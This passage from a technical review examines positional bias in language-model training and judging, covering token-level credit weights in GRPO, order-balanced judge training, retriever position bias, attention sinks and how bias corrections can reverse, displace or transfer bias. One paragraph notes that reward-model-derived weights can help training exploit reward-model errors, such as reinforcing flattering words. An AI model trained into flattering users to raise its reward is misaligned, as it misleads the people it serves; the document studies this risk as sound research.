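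The method fixes this by keeping only the influence that reaches the answer. Suppose an early token has a link of 0.6 to a remark that the solution later drops, and a link of 0.2 to a step that the answer relies on. If 0.1 of the remark's influence and 0.9 of the step's influence reach the answer, the token's total influence on the answer is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.24$. A quarter of that goes through the remark and three quarters through the step, so the links become 0.25 and 0.75. The method then sends one unit of flow from the prompt to the answer and measures how much passes through each token. The 40% of tokens with the most flow get a weight of 1.5 in GRPO, and the rest get 1.

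With responses of up to about 1,000 tokens, average accuracy on five math benchmarks rose from 37.1% to 39.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 39.4% to 43.4% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Giving the same extra weight to random tokens had almost no effect (37.2% and 39.6%), which rules out the larger average weight as the cause. Tracing the flow also worked better than choosing tokens by their highest attention score, which gave 38.6% and 41.3%.

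The flow can still be larger for earlier tokens, whatever their content. Suppose each token attends equally to all earlier ones, so that attention contains no information about content. With one prompt token, three response tokens and an answer token, the response tokens carry $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac14$ of the flow. The flow through token $k$, counting from the start of the prompt, is proportional to $1/k$, so the top 40% would be the first 40% of the response. If each token instead attended only to the one before it, all of them would carry the same flow. Real models are somewhere between these two cases.

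None of the main baselines chooses tokens by position, so the size of this effect in training is unknown. It is unlikely to explain everything, because high-flow tokens recur throughout a response, often at punctuation marks, line breaks and repeated symbols. Delimiters such as punctuation account for most of the benefit. When Dong and colleagues gave extra weight only to high-flow delimiters, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.8%, compared with 37.6% when they gave it only to high-flow words and other content. An obvious control would be to give extra weight to every delimiter, without computing flow.

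The researchers have causal evidence that these tokens matter. Blocking attention to the 20% of tokens with the most flow changed 46% of answers, compared with 30% for random tokens and 15% for those with the least flow. But this test doesn't distinguish between sinks and tokens that pass on information. Cunningham and Cirone note that removing sinks also disrupts a model badly, even though sinks carry almost no meaning.

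### Weights from reward-model gradients

Gradients measure a token's effect on the reward model's score directly, which avoids some of the problems with attention. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* uses them to estimate $d_t$, the effect on the score of making token $t$ more likely. The weights are

$$w_t = T\,\text{softmax}_t(A\,d_t/\tau),$$

where $\tau$ controls how uneven they are. Suppose a response has three tokens with $d_t$ of 1, 0 and −1, and $\tau$ is 1. If the advantage is +1, the weights are 2.0, 0.7 and 0.3, so training mainly reinforces the token that the reward model likes. If the advantage is −1, the order reverses, and training mainly suppresses the token it dislikes. Attention can't make this distinction, because it has no sign. The method raises $\tau$ until almost every weight lies between 0.25 and 4, and it leaves the weights of line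 breaks and end markers at 1.

The researchers compared the method with GRPO on general instructions. Each cell gives the win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Starting model | GRPO | Gradient weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.4 / 28.5 | 49.6 / 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 72.8 / 73.6 | 73.7 / 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 9.7 / 2.8 | 12.6 / 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.6 / 8.4 | 27.1 / 9.4 |

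The gains for Qwen3-14B-Instruct are smaller than the variation between training runs, but the gains for Qwen3-14B-Base are very large. Other ways of extracting credit from the reward model did no better overall than GRPO on the Base model. One of them also used gradients but ignored which way the update would push each token (36.4 and 29.7).

This method is more directly exposed to the architecture's bias than the others, because its gradients run from the last token's output back to each input, like those that Chowdhury and Herasimchyk's group used to measure positional influence. If the reward model's gradients are U-shaped, $d_t$ will tend to be larger in magnitude at both ends. Suppose $d_t$ is +2 and −2 for two tokens at the ends and +0.5 and −0.5 for two in the middle. With an advantage of +1 and $\tau = 2$, the weights are 2.11 and 0.29 at the ends and 1.00 and 0.61 in the middle.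 The weights average 1.2 at the ends and 0.8 in the middle, even though $d_t$ sums to zero in both places.

In the paper, shuffling the weights among the tokens of a response lowered the win rates to 32.6% and 27.0%, below plain GRPO. Shuffling destroys both any positional pattern in the weights and their match to the content, so we can't tell from this test which one produced the gain. Exchanging weights between responses at the same relative position would remove the match to content but keep the positional pattern.

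### What measurement adds and what it costs

| Weight | Adapts to | Extra computation | Error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed curve | At most the response's length | Almost none | Wrong shape for the task or model |
| Accumulated disagreement (*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation*) | Where the student and teacher disagree | No extra teacher runs | Always falls, even without drift |
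| Reward-model attention (Chan and colleagues) | What the reward model attends to | Almost none | Sinks and recency; good and bad parts get the same sign |
| Attention flow (Dong and colleagues) | Routes from prompt to answer | 2–5% more time | Possible preference for early tokens; needs an identifiable answer |
| Reward-model gradients (*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*) | What would raise the score | 6–9% more GPU time | Positional bias and other errors of the reward model |

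Saving compute is therefore a weak argument for fixed weights, at least against these methods. A better argument is that measured weights can fail in ways that a smooth curve can't. Attention flow, for example, works only within a narrow range of weights. Raising the weight on high-flow tokens from 1.5 to 2 lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 39.4% to 33.3%, well below plain GRPO. Using the flow itself as the weight lowered accuracy to 28.7%, because a few tokens carry most of the flow.

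*ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) found a similar concentration in simpler measured weights. The experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model and training small matrices added to it. They tested three kinds of weights, based on how surprising each token was, how much it reduced the model's uncertainty, and how far its probability had moved from the original model's. All three were as concentrated as if 5–7% of the tokens had shared all the credit equally, or about 25 to 35 tokens in a 500-token solution. When the model always chose its most likely token, flat weights gave the highest accuracy on math problems, 62%, compared with 52–60% for the three measured weights. Lafuente-Mercado's own method, which weights tokens by how much the added matrices change the model's internal representation, spread credit more widely and reached 59%.

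With one training run per method and 200 test problems, most of these differences could be noise. Every run used LoRA, so the experiment also can't show that LoRA causes the concentration. Language models already predict most tokens with near certainty, so weights based on surprise would probably be concentrated anyway. The gradient weights also worked with LoRA, but they are capped at 4, which prevents a few tokens from getting all the weight.

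Another drawback of weights that come from a reward model is that they help training exploit the model's mistakes. If a reward model likes flattery, its gradients will be largest on the flattering words, and training will reinforce those words the most. A fixed weight would reinforce them only as much as their neighbors. Chan and colleagues warn that better optimization could make such exploitation worse, although they saw no sign of it in their experiments. For Qwen3-14B-Base, at least, the gradient weights improved the responses as well as the score. Seven evaluators compared the gradient-weighted model's responses with those of GRPO and two other credit methods, and the gradient-weighted model won on 65% of 120 prompts.

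## Training experiments that balance order or change where the loss falls

An alternative to weighting the tokens a model writes is to train it on the same content in different positions and reward the same answer each time. This targets biases in how the model reads, and developers don't need to know the shape of the bias to do it.

### Rewarding a judge only when both orders are right

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained pairwise judges with GRPO on 22,000 pairs of responses. They built each pair so that they knew which response was better, for example by matching a correct math solution with an incorrect one. A judge normally earned a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. In one variant, it earned the reward only if it picked the better response in both orders.

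The two rewards differ most when the judge can't tell which response is better. A judge that always picks the response shown first is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its ordinary reward averages 0.5, the same as guessing. If the reward requires both verdicts to be right, that judge gets 0, while guessing averages 0.25.

The content-and-position model used in *BayesJudge* extends this to less extreme cases. Here $\theta$ is the judge's preference for the better response, and $\beta$ is its preference for the first slot. The table gives the expected reward for a judge with a slot preference ($\beta = 0.5$) and one without ($\beta = 0$).

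| Preference based on content | Ordinary reward: with / without slot preference | Both-orders reward: with / without slot preference |
|---|---|---|
| For the better response ($\theta = 0.5$) | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.44 / 0.53 |
| None ($\theta = 0$) | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.25 |
| For the worse response ($\theta = -0.5$) | 0.31 / 0.27 | 0.06 / 0.07 |

Losing the slot preference increases the ordinary reward only on pairs where the judge already leans toward the better response. Where it leans toward the worse one, the slot preference helps, because it makes one of the two verdicts more likely to be right. Losing the slot preference always increases the both-orders reward. But under that reward, a judge that can't assess quality would also get a higher reward by consistently following some other feature, such as length, than by guessing.

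Whitehouse and colleagues compared these forms of training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the share of pairs the judge got right in both orders, then the flip rate, for JudgeBench and PPE Correctness (12,700 pairs).

| Training | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% / 44.1% | 32.3% / 37.4% |
| Each pair in one random order | 38.3% / 36.7% | 36.6% / 32.9% |
| Each pair in both orders | 39.1% / 36.8% | 42.0% / 27.7% |
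| Both orders, rewarded only if both are right | 43.9% / 28.7% | 45.4% / 26.0% |

On PPE Correctness, training on each pair in both orders didn't reduce verdict flips, but changing the reward did. The new reward didn't raise average accuracy, which stayed at 58–59% in a single order. With it, the judge was right in both orders on about 5% more of the pairs, but also wrong in both on about 3% more. Whitehouse and colleagues used both-order data with the ordinary reward for their main models.

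On JudgeBench, the untrained judge was right 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. After training with the both-orders reward, it was right 52.3% and 64.6% of the time in those same orders. The judge's preferred slot most likely reversed. Training on one random order per pair produced a similar reversal, so the reward may not be the cause.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores each response separately, which rules out order effects but allows ties. It was right on 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs and tied on 9.4%. If we count each tie as half right, its accuracy is 58.5%, about the same as the pairwise judges in a single order, so its main advantage on this benchmark is consistency.

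### Comparing both orders in one training group

GRPO normally compares a judgment only with other judgments of the same prompt. If a judge always picks the first slot, its verdicts are all right in one order and all wrong in the other, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, put both orders into one group. For each pair, the judge writes 16 judgments in each order, and each judgment's advantage is

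$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R_{\text{all}})}{\text{std}(R_{\text{all}})} + \frac{R - \text{mean}(R_{\text{order}})}{\text{std}(R_{\text{order}})}.$$

The first term compares the judgment with all 32, and the second compares it with the 16 in the same order. In the example above, the second term is zero, but the first is +1 for every right verdict and −1 for every wrong one.

Xu and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to math and logic questions. They tested it on JudgeBench and on their own ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs. Each cell gives the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, followed by consistency.

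| Training | Relative training time | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1% / 68.9% | 37.7% / 68.6% |
| One order per pair, slots balanced | 1 | 52.0% / 73.4% | 41.3% / 75.5% |
| Both orders as separate prompts | 2 | 51.7% / 77.7% | 42.0% / 78.0% |
| One group, comparison with all 32 only | 1 | 49.1% / 69.4% | 38.0% / 68.6% |
| One group, both comparisons | 1 | 56.9% / 81.1% | 45.0% / 80.5% |

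Comparing each judgment only with all 32 judgments had almost no effect. Xu and colleagues explain this with the example of a judge that does well in one order and badly in the other. An unusually good judgment in the hard order gets +1.73 when compared with others in its own order, but only +0.29 when compared with all 32. A below-average judgment in the easy order also gets +0.29, so training reinforces it too.

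The full method's advantage may be partly luck. On ReasoningJudgeBench, consistency was 74.9% with 16 judgments per pair, 72.5% with 24, 80.5% with 32 and 80.0% with 64. With 16 or 24 judgments, the method was no better than ordinary GRPO on balanced slots with 32 judgments. If the number of judgments alone caused these differences, consistency should change more smoothly, so repeated runs are needed to show how much of the gain is reliable.

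Balancing the slots also isn't enough without a suitable training method. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the same judge to imitate a larger model's critiques, using balanced slots, its consistency on JudgeBench fell from 68.9% to 62.9%. Their full method reduced accuracy on HHH, a test of judgments about helpfulness and safety, from 83.3% to 77.8%. They attribute this drop to specialization in reasoning, which could have happened without any change in how they handled order.

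Order still affects newer judges. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to imitate a panel discussion. It was consistent on 82.6% of 620 JudgeBench pairs when the order was swapped, compared with 79.4% for a specialized 70-billion-parameter judge.

### A biased judge from balanced data

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a generative reward model that writes a critique comparing two pieces of creative writing and then scores both. They began with critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time. To remove this bias, they kept only pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders. The first response therefore won in exactly half of the 1,000 remaining examples, but the model fine-tuned on them favored the second response.

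Reinforcement learning on pairs in both orders then moved the first slot's share of wins toward 50%. The share still fluctuated between batches, so Jia and colleagues added a weight that depends on the slot. If the first slot wins 60 of 100 comparisons in a batch, the method multiplies the advantage by 0.8 for correct verdicts that favor the first slot and by 1.2 for correct verdicts that favor the second. It doesn't change the advantage for wrong verdicts.

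This is a measured weight, because it reverses automatically if the judge starts to favor the other slot. It reduced the fluctuations in the first slot's share of wins, but the average share had already moved toward 50% without it. Jia and colleagues show its effect on that share, not on accuracy. Many verdicts can still flip when the share is 50%, and they can still be wrong. The model's accuracy on two sets of Chinese writing was 57.5% and 54.8%, not far above chance.

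### Balancing where a retriever finds the answer

Retrieval models, which search systems use to find documents, can also favor information in certain positions. They convert a query and each document into vectors and rank the documents by similarity. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) tested whether training data determine which positions these models favor.

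Researchers had GPT-4o-mini write questions about the beginning, middle or end of Wikipedia articles. They then fine-tuned each of eight pretrained models four times, once on the questions about each part alone and once on an even mix of all three. Each training set had about 41,000 questions and the same distribution of document lengths. The models included some with and some without a causal mask, and they used several kinds of position encoding.

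All eight models did best when the answer was in the part of the text that their training questions had covered. On SQuAD-PosQ, a benchmark that groups questions by the answer's position, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 on questions with the earliest answers after training on questions about the beginnings of texts, and 0.415 after training on questions about the ends. On questions with the latest answers, it scored 0.407 after training on beginnings and 0.702 after training on ends.

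The researchers defined positional sensitivity as $1 - \text{lowest score}/\text{highest score}$ across positions, so a model whose scores range from 0.3 to 0.6 has a sensitivity of 0.5. On SQuAD-PosQ, the even mix cut sensitivity by 57–87% compared with the most sensitive of each model's three deliberately skewed versions, and by 39–76% compared with the least sensitive. The even mix also gave the best average score for five models and came within 0.007 of the best for the other three.

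Yu and colleagues also moved a passage to different places in a document while keeping everything else the same. This changed ModernBERT-base's score by up to 38 points out of 100 after training on beginnings, but by less than one point after training on the even mix.

Some models kept part of their earlier position bias. In GPT-2-medium, query–document similarity was still highest when the relevant passage was at the very end, even after training on beginnings or middles. The researchers also tested longer documents with their sections in reverse order. The three models trained on the even mix scored 4–9 points higher on questions whose answers had moved forward than on those whose answers had moved back. The two groups contained different questions, so position may not explain the whole difference.

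Data can also create a position preference only if the architecture provides information about position. BERT has no causal mask, so its position vectors are its only source of information about word order. When Yu and colleagues set these vectors to zero, training on beginnings or ends no longer produced a preference for either.

Training on an even mix can hurt performance when the position of evidence is informative. In FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, the evidence is mostly near the beginning of documents. Models trained on beginnings averaged 0.491 on FEVER, and those trained on the even mix averaged 0.357. In SciFact, where evidence is more spread out, the even mix did better, at 0.393 against 0.351. Developers therefore have to decide whether the skew in their data will also appear in the documents people search.

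### Training weak positions to match strong ones

Pos2Distill uses a model's performance at its best position to improve its performance at other positions. In *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) give a model a question and 20 documents, one of which contains the answer. The model answers with that document in first place, where it does best. They then move the document to several other places and train the model to give each token of that answer the same probabilities as before. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the target probabilities.

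The method gives more weight to positions that are harder to match, based on the size of the mismatch during training. Another loss term, called anchoring, protects performance at the first position. The table shows how each part changed the accuracy of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat at each position of the document containing the answer.

| Training | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 57.3% | 56.9% | 57.3% | 60.9% |
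| Matching probabilities | 61.7% | 64.3% | 65.6% | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Plus more weight on hard places | 64.5% | 66.5% | 67.8% | 67.3% | 67.4% |
| Plus anchoring | 69.9% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 67.5% |

Matching probabilities alone reversed the bias. Before training, the model was 12.7 points more accurate with the document in first place than in last place. Afterward, it was 5.9 points less accurate with the document in first place. Anchoring recovered most of the accuracy lost in first place, and the full method left a gap of 2.6 points between the best and worst positions. Average accuracy rose from 61.2% to 68.4%, although accuracy in first place remained 3.7 points lower than before training.

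The improvement carried over to longer inputs. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on sets of 20 documents, then tested it on sets of 50. The gap between its best and worst positions was 3.0 points, compared with 17.8 for the original model. Larger models started with less bias. For Qwen2.5-32B, the method reduced the gap on one set of questions from 7.0 to 3.8 points.

Pos2Distill doesn't require a curve for the whole input, but developers have to know which position is best, and that depends on the task. For questions that require combining two documents, Wang and colleagues found that models did best with both documents together at the end, so they trained the models on reasoning written with the documents in that arrangement. This reduced Qwen2.5-7B's gap between arrangements from 11.6 to 4.8 points.

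### Where the loss falls

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, changed which positions counted toward the loss and kept the content the same, whereas the experiments so far moved the content. They trained a network of about one million parameters from scratch to look up a value in a 96-token sequence, most of it filler. In one version, the loss covered only the answer at the end. In the other, the network also had to predict the next token at every position.

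The network put an average of 31.6% of its attention on the first token when trained with a loss on every position, and 4.9% when trained with a loss on the answer alone. Recall was nearly the same, at 32.0% and 33.3% respectively. Loss on the answer alone is an extreme positional prior, with a weight of 1 on the answer and 0 everywhere else, so the experiment shows that such a prior can change how a model distributes attention.

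Rizwan and colleagues attribute the sink to the fact that attention weights must sum to 1. When a layer has no useful token to attend to, the weight must still go somewhere, and computing the loss at every position creates many such cases. This fits the theory that the causal mask makes the first token a likely place for a sink, while training determines whether one forms.

But the network trained only on answers may have had little sink because it learned little. An untrained network has nearly even attention. When attention is spread evenly, the first token gets half the weight at the second token and about 1% at the 96th. The average over the whole sequence is 4.4%, very close to the 4.9% that Rizwan and colleagues measured. Recall was poor in both versions, since picking at random from the four values in the sequence would give 25%.

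The size of the effect is also uncertain. Across three runs with loss on every position, attention to the first token was 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. With loss on the answer alone, it ranged from 4.6% to 5.1%. Adding the extra predictions changed the task and the amount of training signal, as well as where the loss fell. A better control would keep the number of predictions constant and move them to different parts of the sequence.

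A smaller attention sink doesn't necessarily mean less positional bias in recall. Rizwan and colleagues tested longer sequences on the network trained with loss on every position. Attention to the first token fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768, while recall went from 10.9 points better for early evidence to 15.2 points better for late evidence. These differences are noisy, but they provide no evidence that the sink and the recall bias increase and decrease together.

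The experiment provides only limited evidence about fine-tuning. It shows that where the loss falls can help create a sink in a small network trained from scratch. The fixed weights that developers use in fine-tuning are usually much milder and apply to models that already have sinks.

### The cost of reordering

Training on both orders as separate prompts doubles the computation, as in Xu and colleagues' comparison. Their own method avoids this by dividing the same number of judgments between the two orders. Pos2Distill uses about four to six rearranged prompts for each question. This extra computation is needed only once, during training, whereas running an existing judge in both orders doubles the computation for every comparison.

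Balanced data can take a lot of work to produce, even when training takes no longer. Yu and colleagues generated almost three million questions, of which 481,000 passed their test for clearly concerning only one part of a document. About 70% of those were about the beginning, and the researchers had to discard most of these beginning questions to balance the training sets.

Reordering also works only when the content keeps its meaning in any order. Developers can swap two candidate responses or shuffle search results, but shuffling the paragraphs of a contract may change what it means. Yu and colleagues' training method avoids this problem by leaving each document intact and varying which part the question is about.

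Neither approach works for the tokens of a response. If one step of a solution is $x = 4$ and the next is $3x = 12$, the second step depends on the first. Moving it to the front would change its meaning and the context from which the model predicts it. A few responses, such as lists of unrelated tips, can be reordered, but most can't. Developers therefore can't cancel a distortion at certain response positions by balancing the order, and still have to estimate its shape to correct it.

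## Whether corrections remove the bias or move it

A developer can misestimate the shape of a distortion, or estimate it correctly for one model and then apply that estimate to another. The gap the correction targets may then shrink on the developer's own test while the bias persists in another form. A correction can have four outcomes, and each needs its own measurement.

| Outcome | What happens | Measurement that reveals it |
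|---|---|---|
| Removal | The gap between positions closes and accuracy holds up | Accuracy at every position, before and after |
| Reversal | The favored and neglected positions trade places | The gap with its sign, not just its size |
| Displacement | The advantage moves to positions nobody corrected | The whole curve, including those positions |
| Transfer | Another feature, such as length, gains influence | That feature in the responses the trained model writes |

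These outcomes can occur together, and any of them can be partial. An average can make partial removal look complete. On *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the average preference for the first slot was a modest 0.14, but the judges kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the responses swapped places.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows the same problem in a correction. A Qwen judge preferred the first slot, so the researchers added a clause favoring the second to its prompt. The judge's average position effect fell 84%, from 0.212 to 0.034. Two-to-two ties in which it always picked the first slot fell from 11.0% to 4.2% of all votes, but ties in which it always picked the second rose from 1.0% to 3.1%, and other ties also became more common. The total share of ties fell by only 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Much of the improvement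 in the average therefore came from opposite errors cancelling out.

### Reversal

In Pos2Distill, order-balanced training that matched probabilities alone turned a preference for the first document into a preference for the last. The closest documented case for reward models concerns length, so it applies to position only by analogy.

Fein and colleagues paired each math question with a wrong solution, a right solution of about 171 words, and a verbose rewrite of the right solution of about 477 words. They measured how often each reward model scored the right solution above the wrong one. They tried to correct the length bias by removing a direction from the model's internal representation, as they did for position. The table gives accuracy in percent and differences in percentage points.

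| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Difference | Difference after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 | −5.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, has the familiar preference for long answers. Developers trained the other four on data curated to prevent that preference, and all four penalize verbosity instead. AllenAI-Llama-8B does little better than chance when the right solution is verbose. Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect. But they compared different models, and nobody trained AllenAI-Llama-8B both with and without the curated data.

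The last column shows why accuracy has to be reported with the gap. DeBERTa's gap almost vanished, but its accuracy afterward was about 46% on both kinds of solution. The model had been responding to length and had no other way to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correction reduced a penalty on length in math, raising accuracy on verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. But it also strengthened the correlation between the model's scores and response length on RewardBench2, from 0.37 to 0.44. That correlation doesn't prove bias, because longer responses may deserve higher scores there.

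Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested the same reward models before and after applying a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across all prompts together, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the correlation reversed to negative for all four newer models on AlpacaEval, and for three of them it was larger in size than before the correction. The correlation within a prompt is the one that matters for GRPO. A positional correction could fail in the same way if its designer checked only the average over all tasks.

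### Displacement

The best evidence on whether corrections move the bias comes from attention sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how the smallest GPT-2 model forms a sink at the first position. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the first position's vector into a signal with three extremely large components. Every query in later layers includes a fixed term, the query bias, which matches that signal. Later tokens therefore give the first position a high attention score whatever the text contains.

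The researchers disrupted this mechanism at several points and measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of a 40-token text to the first position.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the three matching columns of the key weights | 0.367 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Swap the processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
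| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Erase the first token's identity | 0.561 |

The first two changes weakened the sink. Replacing the first position vector nearly eliminated it, and swapping the processed signals moved it. After the swap, the first position received almost exactly what it would if attention were spread evenly (about 0.034 on this measure), so checking only that position would wrongly suggest that the swap had removed the sink.

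The same caution applies to a gate that scales down the output of attention. Kim, Shin and Park's *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the gate cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in earlier work, but that figure alone can't rule out that the bias moved to other positions. The paper's own tests provide better evidence because they identified sinks by the attention they received, regardless of position. In those tests, the gate weakened the mark that these tokens left on the output.

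In other models the sink can move with a token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the special token that normally begins a text to position 16, and a sink appeared there in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B.

Training can also determine which token becomes the sink. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, placed a fixed token at the same position in every text during pretraining. The fixed token became the sink when it was at position 2, but the first token became the sink again when the fixed token was about 16 or more tokens into the text.

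A weight tied to a token's index can't adjust to a sink whose position depends on the content. A correction designed for one model's mechanism may also have no effect in another. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks still form in models without a query bias, without feed-forward networks or without position encodings. These experiments changed or measured attention, not the weights on a training loss, so they show that displacement is possible but not that a positional prior causes it.

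### Partial removal

Attention sorting is a way to help a model find one relevant document among many. A program measures how much attention the model gives each document, then moves the most-attended documents to the end, where many models use information best. Repeating the cycle usually works better than sorting once. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, asked whether repetition is necessary only because position distorts the first measurement.

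The correction estimates a curve of attention by position from the documents that receive little attention, which are probably irrelevant. It then subtracts this curve from the raw attention, or divides the raw attention by it, and sorts the documents once. The table gives accuracy on prompts of about 28,000 tokens.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
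| One sort | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One sort with correction | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts | 95.5% | 70.7% |

On YaRN-Llama, which strongly favors recent text, the correction closed 37% of the gap between sorting once and sorting five times. It changed nothing on LLaMA-2-7B-32K, because one uncorrected sort already put the relevant document at position 165 of about 166 on average, leaving almost no room for improvement.

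Tang and colleagues infer that repeated sorting does more than correct position bias. That may be right, but an inaccurate curve would leave the same kind of shortfall. They could check with a more accurate curve, averaged over many prompts in which the relevant document appears at every position. The 37% may also be optimistic, because they chose each model's settings on the same questions they used to report results.

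### Transfer to another feature

A correction can also reduce position bias but change something else. Lamparth and colleagues showed this kind of side effect with a correction for length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed these problems.

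Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both. The researchers suggest that it discouraged hedging, which takes extra words. Shorter answers may also have reduced accuracy directly by leaving less room for reasoning. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

A simple calculation shows when a correction will spill over. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weight $g_i$ on feature $i$, and the features of the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution. If training can reach the best policy under a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, removing feature $i$ from the reward changes the average of feature $j$ by

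$$\Delta_j = -\frac{g_i}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(\phi_i,\phi_j),$$

where the covariance is over the starting model's own responses. Suppose both features have a standard deviation of 1, $g_i/\beta$ is 0.5 for length, and length and confidence have a correlation of −0.4. Removing the reward for length then makes responses half a standard deviation shorter and 0.2 standard deviations more confident. If the two features were uncorrelated, confidence wouldn't change.

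The same formula applies when a reward model favors the first option. If the starting model tends to write shorter answers when it chooses that option, correcting the preference will also make its answers longer.

Benchmarks for reward models score a fixed set of responses. A theorem by Lamparth and colleagues shows that no such score can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality, even if the benchmark includes every response's true quality. The same corrected reward model, with the same benchmark score, can improve one starting model and make another overconfident if features are correlated differently in the two. Developers therefore have to examine the responses that a model writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction methods, and none of the publications reported enough to establish that the method had removed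 a bias without moving it.

Corrections for social bias show similar side effects. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), methods aimed at racial bias lowered a combined score for language quality and lack of stereotyping by 1.7 points on race and 3.2 points on professions, which they didn't target.

### Telling bias from quality

A correction also needs an estimate of the bias that doesn't include genuine differences in quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, worked out when comparisons by a judge can provide one. In their model, the log-odds that response $a$ beats response $b$ when $a$ comes first are

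$$\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa.$$

Here $\theta$ is quality, $x$ is 1 for an elaborate response and 0 for a terse one, $c$ is the judge's preference for elaboration, and $\kappa$ is its preference for the first slot.

Suppose a judge's log-odds of preferring an elaborate response to a terse one are 1.4 when the elaborate response comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. Swapping the order identifies the slot preference, which is half the difference, or $\kappa = 0.4$. The remaining 1.0 is the difference in quality plus $c$, the judge's bias toward elaborate responses. The elaborate response could be better by 1.0 with no bias, equally good with a bias of 1.0, or better by 2.0 with a bias of −1.0. All three cases lead to the same verdicts, however many comparisons the judge makes.

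Forty-eight sets of real verdicts contained no information about how to divide the total, and making 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. Corrections that produce a value for $c$ get it from an assumption, usually that elaborate responses are no better on average than terse ones.

The correction's effect depends on whether elaboration is related to quality. On test sets where the two were unrelated, the correction raised recall of the five best responses among 30 by 0.20 to 0.32 for five inexpensive judges. On SummEval, where longer summaries tend to be better, it lowered recall of the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

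Correcting an unbiased judge can also make its results worse. In a simulation, the correction lowered such a judge's recall from 0.86 to 0.79, equivalent to missing one more of the five best responses in roughly every third list. Averaging over both orders can also do harm when it turns contradictory verdicts into ties, as Soumik found on adversarial pairs.

Xu and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to write the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, so that quality cancels when the judge compares them. The other is to collect a few trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if the corrected judge agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten or more trusted verdicts, no correction passed this check in the cases where length was a legitimate sign of quality. However, with ten verdicts, only 34% of the warranted corrections passed.

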